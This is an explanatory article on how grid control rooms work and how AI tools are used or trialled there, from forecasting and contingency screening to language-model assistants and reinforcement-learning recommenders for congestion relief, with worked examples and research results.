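# AI in electricity grid operation: from tools that speed up work to full automation, and what happens to the human operator

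## What do grid operators do, and what is already automatic?

A transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines, transformers and substations that carries electricity from power stations to towns and large industrial users. In each region, one company, the system operator, is responsible for keeping supply equal to demand and every line within its limits. The people who do this work hour by hour are called operators, or dispatchers in some countries. They work in a control room in shifts, day and night.

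Artificial intelligence was first used in grid operation to forecast demand. System operators and researchers now also use or test it to screen for potential problems, propose actions and, in the newest designs, carry out multi-step operating tasks. It is hard to judge whether these systems will change the operator's job or end it without knowing what the job involves. Much of grid operation was automatic, and most substations no longer had resident staff, long before anyone applied machine learning to the grid.

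### Frequency

All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and their common speed sets the grid's frequency: 60 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) in North America, 50 in Europe. When generators supply more than customers use, the machines speed up and frequency rises. When they supply too little, it falls. An analogy in NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) makes frequency the water level in a town's tanks, with power stations as the pumps. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids.)

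When a large generator fails, which happens somewhere in North America daily, the grid's frequency falls. For the first seconds, the remaining machines slow the fall by giving up some of the energy in their spinning mass. Each machine's governor, a speed controller much like a car's cruise control, then senses the lower frequency and raises output. The strength of this response depends on the governor's droop setting. With a typical droop of 5 per cent, a generator would go to full output for a frequency error of 5 per cent, or 3 Hz, so a 500-megawatt (MW) unit with spare capacity raises its output by about 10 MW when frequency falls by 0.06 Hz. If frequency keeps falling, under-frequency relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds or less.

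Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 Hz. That is the task of automatic generation control (AGC), a program in the control room's computers, which works from a quantity that engineers call the area control error, or ACE:

ACE = (actual net exchange − scheduled net exchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Exchange is the power flowing between one balancing area and its neighbours, with inflow as a negative number. B, also negative, is the area's share of the duty to support frequency, in MW per 0.1 Hz. The full formula also includes a small correction for meter error. In NERC's worked example, an area with a B of −50 has bought 300 MW, 310 MW are flowing in, and frequency is 60.01 Hz. The ACE is then −10 − (−5), or −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more even though frequency is slightly high, because it is taking 10 MW more than it bought. The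 computers repeat this calculation at least every six seconds, and AGC sends raise or lower signals to the generators without an operator approving each one.

### Line limits, voltage and the N-1 rule

A grid can be at risk even when supply matches demand. Power spreads over every available path according to the electrical properties of the lines, regardless of who sold it to whom, so one line may overload while others run well below capacity. If the overloaded line trips (disconnects), its flow shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then trip too.

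The main defence is the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. For example, two identical lines that can each carry 1,000 MW might together bring 1,200 MW into a city. Each carries 600 MW, which is within its limit, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all 1,200 MW. The operator must therefore hold the total to 1,000 MW or find another remedy. A grid that has survived one loss may have no margin for the next. When a failure leaves the grid out of compliance, European law requires the system operator to take action to restore compliance as soon as reasonably practicable, according to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*.

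The rule does not account for how likely each failure is. The G-PST Consortium's *Vision for the Control Room of the Future*, which describes practice at the system operators of Australia, California, Texas, Ireland, Denmark and Great Britain, reports little interest in replacing the rule with a calculation of likelihood and cost. Some operators, however, guard against certain double failures when storms or fires approach.

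Voltage, unlike frequency, differs from place to place. Operators keep it in range by connecting or disconnecting equipment at substations, or by asking generators to supply or absorb reactive power. Reactive power sustains electric and magnetic fields in the equipment without delivering net energy.

All of this reaches the control room as measurements. A system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects readings, typically every two to six seconds, and carries commands back to switches. The readings arrive slightly out of step with each other, and some are wrong or missing. A second program, the state estimator, therefore looks for the voltages across the whole grid that best fit them. It usually does this by minimising the sum of (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ², where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is the value the grid model predicts for that reading if the voltages are x, and σᵢ is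 the meter's expected error. This gives more weight to more accurate meters and makes a reading that clashes badly with the rest stand out. Real-time contingency analysis starts from the estimated voltages and checks the grid against the N-1 rule. The software simulates the loss of one element at a time and lists the resulting overloads and voltage problems on the operator's screen.

### A shift in the control room

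PJM, the system operator for a large part of the eastern United States, divides control room work among four positions. A generation dispatcher balances supply and demand and monitors reserves. A power dispatcher is responsible for transmission line security, outages and voltage. A reliability engineer studies the next day's outages, and a shift supervisor leads the room.

In Great Britain, a forecasting team estimates the day's demand and passes the estimate to the control centre (ENCC), where staff plan roughly 24, 12 and 4 hours ahead, according to *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* from NESO, the country's system operator. As demand rises through the morning, operators must decide which power stations should generate more. PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* describes operators who direct producers to raise or lower output while watching for overloads on more than 88,000 miles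 of line. In NESO's *A day in the life of an Assistant National Balancing Engineer*, a British balancing engineer says her energy team has four people.

Meanwhile, a maintenance crew is waiting to work on a line. Planners usually agreed the outage well beforehand. NESO's *Day in the life of* counts 71 engineers and analysts, excluding managers, in the team that did this for Britain in August 2024. But conditions on the day may differ from the plan, and a grid with one line out for maintenance must still survive the loss of another. The operator therefore checks the contingency list again before releasing the line, and may refuse. The next step is switching, which means opening and earthing equipment in a strict order. A wrong step can black out customers or kill a member of the crew. The person who orders the switching may work for a different company from the operator. At PSEG, a New Jersey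 utility, transmission operators run the network under PJM's direction but have their own authority to start emergency procedures, according to PSEG's *Job Titles and Descriptions and Employee Transfers*.

When lightning strikes a line, a protection relay detects the surge of current and opens the circuit breakers before anyone in the control room could read an alarm. Automatic reclosing equipment then tries the line again, and if the fault has cleared, the event is over. If it has not, the operator has to find out what failed, bring the grid back within the N-1 rule and decide whether it is safe to re-energise the line. After a major disturbance, this is slow work even for experienced people. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy, reports hundreds if not thousands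 of alarms in such an event. It also found so little connection between the control room's tools that staff had to read each one separately and draw their own conclusions.

To restore a grid after a blackout, operators first start power stations that can start without outside electricity, then reconnect lines and customers in steps small enough for those stations to keep up. Cassiadoro and colleagues observe that some tasks of this sort are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career, but must still stay competent at them.

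Operators also do paperwork during a shift. The operating procedures of ERCOT (2026), the system operator for most of Texas, include a fill-in-the-blanks notice telling the public that it has cut off load. They also require staff to email details of any event on a set list to the director of control room operations before the shift ends.

### Where people decide, and where they never did

Sorted by speed, the same work looks like this.

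| Time scale | Task | What acts | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Disconnect faulty equipment | Protection relays | None at the time; engineers choose the settings beforehand |
| Under a second to about a minute | Stop a fall in frequency | Inertia, governors, under-frequency relays | None at the time |
| Signals every few seconds, results over minutes | Return frequency and exchanges to schedule | AGC | Watches, and adjusts by hand if needed |
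| Minutes | Choose the cheapest safe output for each generator | Economic dispatch software | Checks the result, corrects or overrides it |
| Minutes to hours | Relieve overloads, switch equipment, restore supply | Operators, with simulation tools | Decides and gives the orders |
| Hours to days | Forecast demand, schedule power stations and outages | Planners and operators, with software | Decides, or inherits the plan |

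People never made the decisions in the first two rows, because no one could make them in time. NERC explains that governors respond within milliseconds to seconds, independently of operators and AGC. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) allows either manual or automated dispatch at the AGC level, so AGC software does work that a person could do and in some places still does.

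Economic dispatch has moved furthest towards automation. Software finds the output of every generator that meets demand at the lowest total cost while respecting each line's limit, including the limits that would apply after any single failure. Many American markets run this calculation about every five minutes and send the results to the generators. Operators now use their judgement mainly on problems the calculation doesn't handle, such as a power station that doesn't follow its instructions or an incorrect limit in the grid model. The automation of voltage control varies more. At some of the six companies in the G-PST Consortium's report, operators still handle it by hand, asking the network's owner to take an action or meet a target voltage.

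To explain why some work is hard to automate, the G-PST Consortium uses a scheme that Jens Rasmussen, who studied human performance, published in 1983. Skill-based work means following a signal, as in routine generation dispatch. Rule-based work means following a procedure, as in switching. Knowledge-based work means diagnosing a situation that no procedure fits and devising a plan for it. The consortium recommends automating the first two so that operators can concentrate on the third. However, in the same passage it describes rule-based tasks as both ideal for automation and challenging to automate. One likely reason for the difficulty is that a switching procedure is written for a grid in the condition its author expected, and part of the operator's skill is noticing when the grid is not in that condition.

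### Fixed rules, learning software and three kinds of AI

Almost nothing in that table is AI. Engineers wrote the relay's threshold, the ACE formula and the dispatch problem, and another engineer can read them and work out what the equipment will do in a given case. Machine-learning systems get their behaviour from data. A demand forecaster trained on years of weather and consumption holds thousands or millions of numerical weights, and testing is the main way to find out how it will respond to an unfamiliar day. Other AI systems plan their own sequence of steps towards a goal instead of following one that somebody wrote. Whether a system is AI does not depend on how fast or independently it acts, since a relay acts alone without any AI and a neural-network forecast may not switch any equipment.

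One of the three kinds of AI at issue in control rooms is the speed-up tool, which does one bounded task faster and leaves the decision to the operator. Forecasting is the oldest example and has used neural networks for decades. Newer examples include assistants that answer staff questions about desk procedures and a tool for interpreting alarms. *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from ISON, a network of system operators, describes the assistants. A US national laboratory presents the alarm tool in *Control Room of the Future* (Choi).

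A recommender proposes grid actions, such as moving generation from one power station to another to relieve a line, and an operator accepts, changes or rejects them. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how machine learning can offer its operators real-time recommendations, but this refers to potential more than actual use. Using 2022 data, the G-PST Consortium found that system operators had struggled to deploy machine learning for anything beyond forecasting. It attributed this to inconsistent data, security requirements and a lack of on-site computing power.

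An operating agent takes a goal, plans steps, calls other software and can carry out actions. To clear an overload, it might fetch the latest state estimate, run the contingency analysis, simulate several changes in generation, draft the instructions and, if it has permission, send them. Researchers grade such agents by level of autonomy.

A control room can use all three kinds of AI at once, with a forecast feeding a recommender while an agent prepares outage paperwork. They are not successive stages, since a company may adopt an agent for one job without ever having bought a recommender. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a brochure from the international association of grid engineers, likewise treats forecasting, maintenance planning and decision support as parallel uses.

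### Approval, override and full automation

Systems with the same capabilities can give people different kinds of control. Under approval, or "human in the loop", the system acts only after a person agrees. Under override, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself and a person can stop or reverse the action. If the operator is out of the room, busy or asleep, a system that needs approval can't act, while one that is only subject to override can continue.

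Full automation goes further. Routine and emergency operation both run with no person needed in real time, and people only set goals and limits. The term applies here to the grid as a whole. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, use "fully automated" for single functions, such as load balancing within milliseconds. Every grid with protection relays has had automation in that narrower sense for generations. They treat setting goals and limits as a separate mode, "human in command", and reserve it for crises. They suggest override for steady running and approval for restoring service, because a mistake during restoration could do serious harm. They base this division on the literature and have not tried it in a control room, but ordinary grids already run several modes side by side, as they say is possible. During the lightning strike, the relay acted with nobody involved,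 AGC ran while an operator watched, and the line stayed off until a person agreed to re-energise it.

NERC sorts AI in system operations into three modes: decision support, co-pilot and active control. The modes depend mainly on how close the software comes to acting on the grid, so they only partly match the terms above. Decision support leaves the action to the operator, as do speed-up tools and recommenders that need approval. A co-pilot shares the work, and whether the operator's role is approval or override depends on which steps the software may take without being asked. Active control could mean a system that the operator can halt at any moment, or one that finishes acting before the operator notices.

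## Which AI tools are in use, and which parts of the work do they speed up?

System operators still use machine learning day to day mainly for forecasting. Most tools that screen for failures, sort alarms, check maintenance requests or answer questions in plain language are still in trials or research.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, sorts the uses of AI in electricity companies into four groups: detecting faults and unusual readings; predicting; optimising and controlling; and business and customer work. Systems that propose or take actions belong to the optimising and controlling group, and most tools that speed up work belong to the other three. Large utilities can build and test their own AI, but smaller ones often buy software that already contains it and have little power to get the supplier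 to change it.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Past demand, weather forecasts, calendar | Expected demand for each coming interval | Decides how much generation and reserve to have ready |
| Wind and solar forecast | Weather forecasts, recent output, location and size of each plant | Expected output, often with a range | Decides how much backup to hold in case output is lower |
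| Anomaly detection | Measurements, alarms or prices | Items that do not fit the usual pattern | Finds the cause and corrects it |
| Failure screening | Present state of the grid, list of possible failures | Short list of failures likely to break a limit | Chooses a remedy |
| Outage handling | Maintenance request, past requests, procedures | Possible errors, similar cases, relevant passages | Approves, changes or refuses the outage |
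| Report drafting | Logs, requests and readings | Draft summary | Checks and corrects it |
| Question answering | A question in ordinary words, a store of documents | An answer, ideally with references | Checks the source and decides what to do |

### Forecasts

In August 2025 ERCOT described two machine-learning forecasts that update every hour. One predicts how much energy the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and the other predicts how much electricity large flexible loads (big customers that can change their demand quickly) will use. Both cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. Seven types of model each produce a forecast, and the tool averages them.

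The models retrain each day on the previous ten days of data, so they can adjust to new batteries and customers. But if those ten days were mild, the data contain no example of a cold snap. ERCOT therefore runs a separate neural network for some kinds of extreme weather.

In a typical week, the large-load forecast was wrong by an average of 6.62 per cent, or 185 MW. Between 4 and 7 pm, the average error was 16.01 per cent, or 449 MW. One likely reason is that these customers cut their consumption when prices rise, and the timing is hard to predict. The battery forecast was more accurate in those hours than over the whole week, so an operator needs to know each forecast's error at each time of day.

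A more accurate or earlier forecast can change an operator's decision. Suppose a power station needs six hours to start. If the forecast shows at noon that solar output will fall faster than planned at 6 pm, the operator can still order the station to start. If the forecast doesn't show this until 3 pm, the operator can use only batteries and power stations that start faster. Computing the forecast in a second instead of a minute would make no difference in either case.

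### Screening for failures

Real-time contingency analysis already checks single failures without AI. According to *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025), MISO, the system operator for much of the central United States, runs more than 10,000 contingency cases every five minutes. A faster method would add little to these checks, which follow the N-1 rule of considering one failure at a time. It could help more with pairs of failures, which are far more numerous.

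A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of lines. If an exact calculation takes 0.1 seconds per pair, one processor needs about 14 hours to check them all. By then, demand, wind and the set of lines in service will have changed. A learned approximation that is 1,000 times faster would do it in about 50 seconds. On a grid as large as MISO's, 10,000 cases would form almost 50 million pairs, and checking them at 120,000 an hour would take more than 17 days.

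With faster checks, an operator can learn before a storm that losing two particular lines would overload a third, and shift generation in time to prevent the overload. Parallel processing could also provide that speed without AI. A hundred processors working in parallel would finish the exact check of 499,500 pairs in a little over eight minutes. However, Choi lists the lack of parallel processing in the industry's software among the hurdles to using AI in grid operation.

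An exact calculation, meaning one that solves the full power-flow equations, starts with a guess at the voltages. It works out how far the power entering each substation differs from the power leaving it, corrects the guess and repeats until the difference is negligible. Engineers have long used a shortcut that is five to ten times faster, called the DC approximation, which ignores reactive power and treats all voltages as normal.

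A learned approximation skips the repeated corrections. Many recent ones are graph neural networks, which represent substations as points and lines as links between them. Each point combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, and after a few rounds the network gives a voltage for every substation. Developers train it on cases that the exact method has already solved. They can also penalise answers that break the power-flow equations, as the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains. In simplified form, training then minimises:

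prediction error + λ × power imbalance at the substations

The number λ sets how heavily the imbalance counts. The penalty makes physically impossible answers less likely but does not rule them out.

### What the approximation misses

Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW and the approximation is off by 2 per cent. If the true flow after two failures is 990 MW, the approximation might give 1,010 MW, a false alarm that will be cleared by the exact calculation run on every flagged pair. But if the true flow is 1,010 MW and the approximation gives 990 MW, the pair isn't flagged, so the exact calculation is never run and the overload is missed.

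Engineers can reduce the risk of missing an overload by adding a margin. If the tool flags every pair with a predicted flow above 950 MW, the hidden overload goes back on the list. A wider margin takes more time because it flags more pairs, and each needs an exact calculation. Checking 5,000 pairs, or 1 per cent of the total, takes more than eight minutes on one processor. Engineers can also test a random sample of the pairs that the tool passed as safe. Checking 3,000 of these takes five minutes. If none causes an overload, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the passed pairs would cause one. In this example, the tool could still have missed nearly 500 such pairs.

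*Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a stricter method for calculating a dispatch that stays safe after a failure. A graph network first estimates the probability that each possible failure would push the grid to a limit, and keeps the failures above a threshold. It then predicts which limits each of these failures would affect. The dispatch calculation uses only this short list, but a full security analysis checks the result and adds back any failure the network wrongly left out. This works when the full check is quick enough to run, as it is for single failures. For all pairs of 1,000 lines, the full check would take the same 14 hours the approximation was meant to save.

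*Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026), which deals with several failures at once, criticizes existing screening methods for not guaranteeing coverage. It therefore compares methods by how many severe cases each finds with the same number of exact checks. The tests use standard research grids, so they do not show how the method would perform on a working system.

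*PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) reports an average voltage error on a small test grid of 0.033 per cent of normal voltage with all lines in service, and 0.072 per cent with two lines out. Averages this low can still hide large errors in the rare cases near a limit, which are the cases that screening has to find.

Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, tested three learned grid models outside their training conditions. Developers call such models foundation models because they intend one model to serve many grids or tasks. One of the three, GENCO, handles power flow, cheapest dispatch and state estimation, and its developers report in *GENCO* (2026) that it copes well with changed conditions. Jolotia and Pareek found clear limits:

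- Adding a line to the grid reduced the accuracy of all three models more than removing one. With longer added lines, a model called LUMINA and a version of GENCO with extra training eventually did worse than the DC approximation.
- All three models became less accurate when demand went beyond the range in their training data, where voltage changes more steeply with each extra megawatt.
- On unfamiliar grids, LUMINA's accuracy fell sharply even at normal demand. The third model, GridSFM, failed on the grid least like those it had trained on.

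The smaller loss of accuracy from removing a line is mildly reassuring, because a line failure removes a line from the grid. But a system operator that has just connected a new line has reason to retest the model, and perhaps retrain it, before relying on it. The errors at high demand are a greater concern, because operators most need reliable screening when the grid is heavily loaded.

ERCOT's 2025 review lists faster security-constrained studies as a potential use of machine learning, so ERCOT was not yet using it for this in daily work. Computing time still limited the scope of ERCOT's real-time studies. If a faster method let ERCOT include more possible failures, some dispatch decisions could change.

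### Unusual prices and floods of alarms

Anomaly detection at ERCOT began with market prices. Most pricing errors came from wrong inputs to the real-time dispatch software, and the existing rule-based check could leave some of them undetected for more than six months. ERCOT's newer tool combines statistical tests with machine learning to find errors and their causes. The 2025 review describes it as deployed in one passage and under development in another, so it is safer to count it as a trial. The staff who validate market results use the tool, and catching an error on the first day keeps it from distorting prices for months.

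Alarms are a more urgent problem for control-room operators, who can face 1,000 an hour, according to *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025). The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), is developing SEA-IT, a tool that uses the location and priority of alarms and the time available to act, and looks up the relevant operating instructions.

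In Kroposki's example, lines appear to be down at many substations, but those substations are also sending no measurements. This could mean that a data link has failed, so SEA-IT prompts the operator to choose whether to restart it. A later prompt offers to change generation, which makes SEA-IT partly a recommender. As a speed-up tool, it could change a decision by helping an operator recognise a failed data link before acting on false information.

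In June 2026, Choi presented a SEA-IT dashboard that runs on a company's own computers. Neither Kroposki nor Choi reports its use in a working control room. Choi also says training data is scarce because confidentiality agreements cover much of the information about real grids.

### Outage requests and reports

California's system operator, CAISO, processes hundreds of outages a day, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Staff read each outage request, look up past cases and procedures, and calculate the effect on the grid. In 2025 CAISO began piloting Genie, a language-model tool from the software supplier OATI.

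By July 2025, staff were testing four parts of Genie separately. One part reads the free-text notes in a request and flags details that do not match. Another finds past outages with similar equipment and locations, and a third drafts nightly summaries for the transmission, reliability and generation departments. OATI's own example of the benefit is a search that narrows hundreds of procedure documents to the three relevant to the operator's current outage.

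*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a user asking which maintenance requests could limit a major transmission route the next day. The tool, Genie, retrieves relevant records and procedures, then uses them to write an answer with references. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented answers less likely and lets the reader check the source. The answer can still be wrong if the tool retrieves an outdated procedure or misreads the right one. CAISO's operators still make the final decision.

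Before the pilot had results, OATI, the supplier, told Latitude Media that California would become the first state to actively manage outages with AI. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still calls the project a pilot and gives no performance figures.

CAISO chose review time as its first measure of success, and in July 2025 it was still working out how long a review takes without Genie. Review time would show if staff approved the same outage in, say, ten minutes instead of thirty, but not if Genie changed their decision by finding a clash with another outage that they would have missed. To measure that, CAISO would need to count the errors that staff catch and miss with and without Genie.

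### Language models that answer questions

In a 2024 report, NREL introduced eGridGPT and called it the first research effort to apply large language models to control-room decisions. The system links a language model to a digital twin, a simulation of the grid that can use live measurements. The operator asks a question in ordinary words, and the simulation can do the calculations that a language model is poorly suited to. Kroposki's list of intended uses includes automated outage studies that would run 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes.

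Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built a simpler research tool called ChatGrid. According to PNNL (2024), a user can ask, for example, about the capacity of the largest wind power plants and get an easy-to-read answer. PNNL has since begun working with Amazon Web Services on tools that combine language models with knowledge of grid physics. The partners are testing these tools in PNNL's operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The centre is a control-room simulator and does not run a grid.

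Other companies offer language models for work outside the control room. Dairyland Power Cooperative introduced a private system called VoltWrite in March 2025 and sells it as a service to other rural cooperatives. Stewart and colleagues give the example of field inspectors using it through augmented-reality glasses.

Security rules limit where such tools can run. According to Kroposki's presentation, NERC's rules for critical infrastructure currently allow no cloud services, and ERCOT writes that some definitions in those rules may need to change before such services can be used. eGridGPT is therefore meant to run on a company's own equipment, even a laptop.

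### How far adoption has gone

NERC surveyed the industry about AI in 2024, but the 47 respondents were not a random sample, so the survey cannot show what share of companies used AI even then. ERCOT, citing a 2024 NERC white paper, says adoption ranges from minimal to full integration. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) reports a survey in which system operators, utilities and software vendors rated possible uses of machine learning as high or low priority. Some of the high-priority uses already included machine learning, but the ratings are opinions and do not show how many companies had adopted it.

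There are no comparable adoption figures for 2025 and 2026. There are signs of wider interest. PJM held a summit on applying AI in October 2026, which *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) describes as an exchange of ideas. New York has also audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. We can't tell from either how many control rooms use AI for anything beyond forecasting.

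The largest recent announcements are about research funding. On 22 July 2026 the US Department of Energy named 278 projects under its Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science. Several concern grid operation. Nearly all the awards are for Phase I, which tests whether an approach works, according to the trade magazine POWER. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads 16 of the projects, including one on decisions in power system planning and operation (PNNL, 2026).

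Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said that learned grid models could speed up studies for connecting data centres by up to a thousand times. That is the developer's own figure. Brookhaven later received a three-year, $14.2 million Phase II project that aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. The project is mainly meant for planning for new customers on the grid. Planners can spend days checking the model's most worrying results with exact calculations, whereas an operator on shift may have only minutes.

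## How does an AI system that recommends grid actions work?

Most research on recommenders deals with congestion, in which a line or transformer carries more power than its limit allows, or would after a failure. Operators' two main remedies are to reroute power by changing how lines connect at substations, and to have some power stations produce less and others more, which is called redispatch.

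*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written with the Dutch system operator TenneT, describes rerouting as the most common remedy. Redispatch is slower to arrange, and the system operator has to compensate producers. Yet *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) calls rerouting a largely unexploited resource, because there are too many possible switching actions to search through. Recommenders are mainly meant to solve that search problem.

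### From overload to approval

Suppose a line with a limit of 1,000 MW will carry 1,080 MW in 20 minutes. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant for such cases, built by the Austrian company enliteAI. A monitoring program compares the state of the grid with its limits. When the program detects or predicts an overload, it starts a search for actions that would remove the overload.

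Many of the candidate actions involve busbars, the heavy conductors in a substation to which lines, transformers and generators connect. A substation often has two, normally joined by a switch, so power arriving on any line can leave on any other. If the operator moves some connections to the second busbar and opens the switch, power arriving at one busbar can leave only by the lines on that busbar. This changes the flows across the wider grid and can reduce the load on a line many kilometres away.

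The software then simulates each candidate, first with all equipment in service and then with one element lost at a time, as the N-1 rule requires. For the overloaded line, the results might look like this:

| Action | Load on the line | Highest load on any line after one failure | Switching steps | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 108% | 131% | 0 | None |
| Split substation A | 94% | 112% | 1 | None |
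| Split substation B | 97% | 98% | 3 | None |
| Move 200 MW of generation | 98% | 99% | 0 | €20,000 |

Splitting substation A gives the lowest load on the line but breaks the N-1 rule. Splitting substation B and moving generation both comply. Splitting B is free but needs three switching steps, each of which adds wear to the equipment and requires the operator to make sure nobody on site is in danger. Moving generation needs no switching but costs €20,000 an hour, assuming a price of €100 per megawatt-hour moved.

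The assistant shows the operator a ranked list of actions with the predicted effect of each. The operator can test a proposal in a simulation before confirming or rejecting it. After an action, new measurements go back to the monitoring program, which checks whether the overload has gone.

In enliteAI's demonstration, the proposals appeared in under three seconds. According to Fuxjäger and colleagues, operators have between a few minutes and several hours to deal with congestion, so the software would use almost none of that time. The demonstration did not measure how long a person needs to judge the proposals.

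### Why the search is hard

A substation with six connections and two busbars has 2⁶ = 64 possible arrangements, because each connection can go on either busbar. Swapping the two busbars makes no electrical difference, so only 32 of these are distinct. In general, a two-busbar substation with n connections has 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct arrangements. Some are useless, such as those that leave a line alone on a busbar with nowhere for its power to go, but the software still has to rule them out.

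The numbers multiply across substations. Two such substations have 32 × 32 = 1,024 joint arrangements, and ten have about a million billion. Limiting the number of substations that may change helps less than one might expect. If a grid has 118 substations of this size, each with 31 alternatives to its present arrangement, and a full calculation takes 0.1 seconds, one processor would need:

- about 6 minutes to try every change at one substation
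- more than 7 days to try every change at two
- about 25 years to try every change at three

These figures leave out the N-1 rule. If the grid has 186 lines, testing the loss of each one for every change at a single substation would take about 19 hours instead of 6 minutes. Planning for the next day is more complex still, because the plan has to set when each switch moves as well as which ones move.

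Experienced operators avoid most of this search because they know which few actions usually work in their area. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, the French system operator, point out that this experience may become less useful as wind and solar power change the pattern of flows.

### Learning which actions to try

Reinforcement learning shortens the search by training a program to pick out promising actions. The program tries actions in a simulation, receives a score after each, and adjusts its choices to raise the total. Researchers call such a program an agent, even when it only makes proposals. For enliteAI's agent, the three basic elements are:

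- **State:** the load on each line, the connections at each substation, and the condition of generators and demand.
- **Action:** every five minutes, a change of connections, a change in generation within the speed the machines allow, a change in the use of storage, or nothing at all.
- **Reward:** a score based on the total overload, which is better the smaller the overload.

In simplified form, the reward at one step is

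r = −Σ max(0, flow / limit − 1)

with the sum taken over all lines. A single line at 108 per cent gives −0.08, and a grid with no overloads gives 0. The agent learns to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps a little less weight. Suppose one action clears the overload at once but causes two lines to reach 110 per cent for one step an hour later. With γ at 0.99, its total is about −0.18. Another action that leaves the present overload in place for one more step and causes no further trouble scores −0.08, so the agent should prefer it.

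The enliteAI team trained its agent with a modified version of AlphaZero, a method first used for chess and Go. A neural network suggests actions for the current state of the grid. The program simulates the most promising ones, then the most promising follow-ups to each, and runs more simulations of sequences that score well. The search results become training data for the network, so its first suggestions improve with each round.

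The agent learns only from the reward, which here counts overloads. The N-1 check comes later, when the assistant ranks its candidates. In the example above, all three remedies clear the overload and would score 0, so this reward doesn't train the agent to avoid splitting substation A, which breaks the N-1 rule. If every candidate that reaches the check breaks the rule, the operator gets a list with no usable options.

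Operators also refuse actions for reasons that no reward or standard check covers. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed grid layouts to an operator, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?", and turned the answers into constraints for the software. The method works only if the operator can put the reason into words and the reason also holds in other situations.

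### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that RTE started. Teams submit programs that control a grid in Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. The 2022 grid had 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators and 7 storage units. Demand and renewable output varied between five-minute steps. Overloaded lines could disconnect automatically, and the program's main task was to keep the grid from collapsing.

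The enliteAI team won in 2022 by combining its agent with a program that calculates redispatch. When congestion occurred, the combined system used either rerouting or redispatch, whichever reduced the highest line load more. If neither was enough, it took the five best rerouting actions, calculated a redispatch for each, and chose among the combinations. Its survival rate was 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for redispatch alone, and it cut the cost of redispatch by 60 per cent.

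The saving was measured against a program that could not reroute power at all. Real operators reroute often, so the saving over what they already do would probably be smaller. Fuxjäger and colleagues also expect lower savings in practice, partly because real grids differ from simulated ones and operators may avoid switching that brings little benefit.

The winning system also acted by itself. When the same agent only recommends actions, the outcome depends on which proposals the operators accept and how long they take to decide, and the competition score does not measure either.

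The teams BYZ-UCSC, ACT SMART and HybridAgent took the first three places in the 2023 competition, which was run from Delft. TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023) also lists talks by TenneT and Elia Group, which runs grids in Belgium and Germany, on the difficulties of moving from the competition to a real grid.

### Trade-offs and wrong forecasts

After the competition, the enliteAI team added a setting, α, that lets the operator choose between switching and redispatch. At 0 the system uses only redispatch, and at 1 it uses only switching. The team tested it on 246 simulated days with congestion. The table shows congestion as a percentage of what would occur with no action, switching as a percentage of its level at α = 1, and redispatch as a percentage of its level at α = 0.

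| α | Congestion left | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.82% | 95.71% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.59% | 20.38% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.61% | 3.35% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

All three mixed settings left less congestion than either remedy alone. However, the plans change unevenly as the setting changes. Between 0.25 and 0.5, redispatch falls by almost four-fifths and switching rises twentyfold, so an operator would need to see the resulting plans and not just choose a number.

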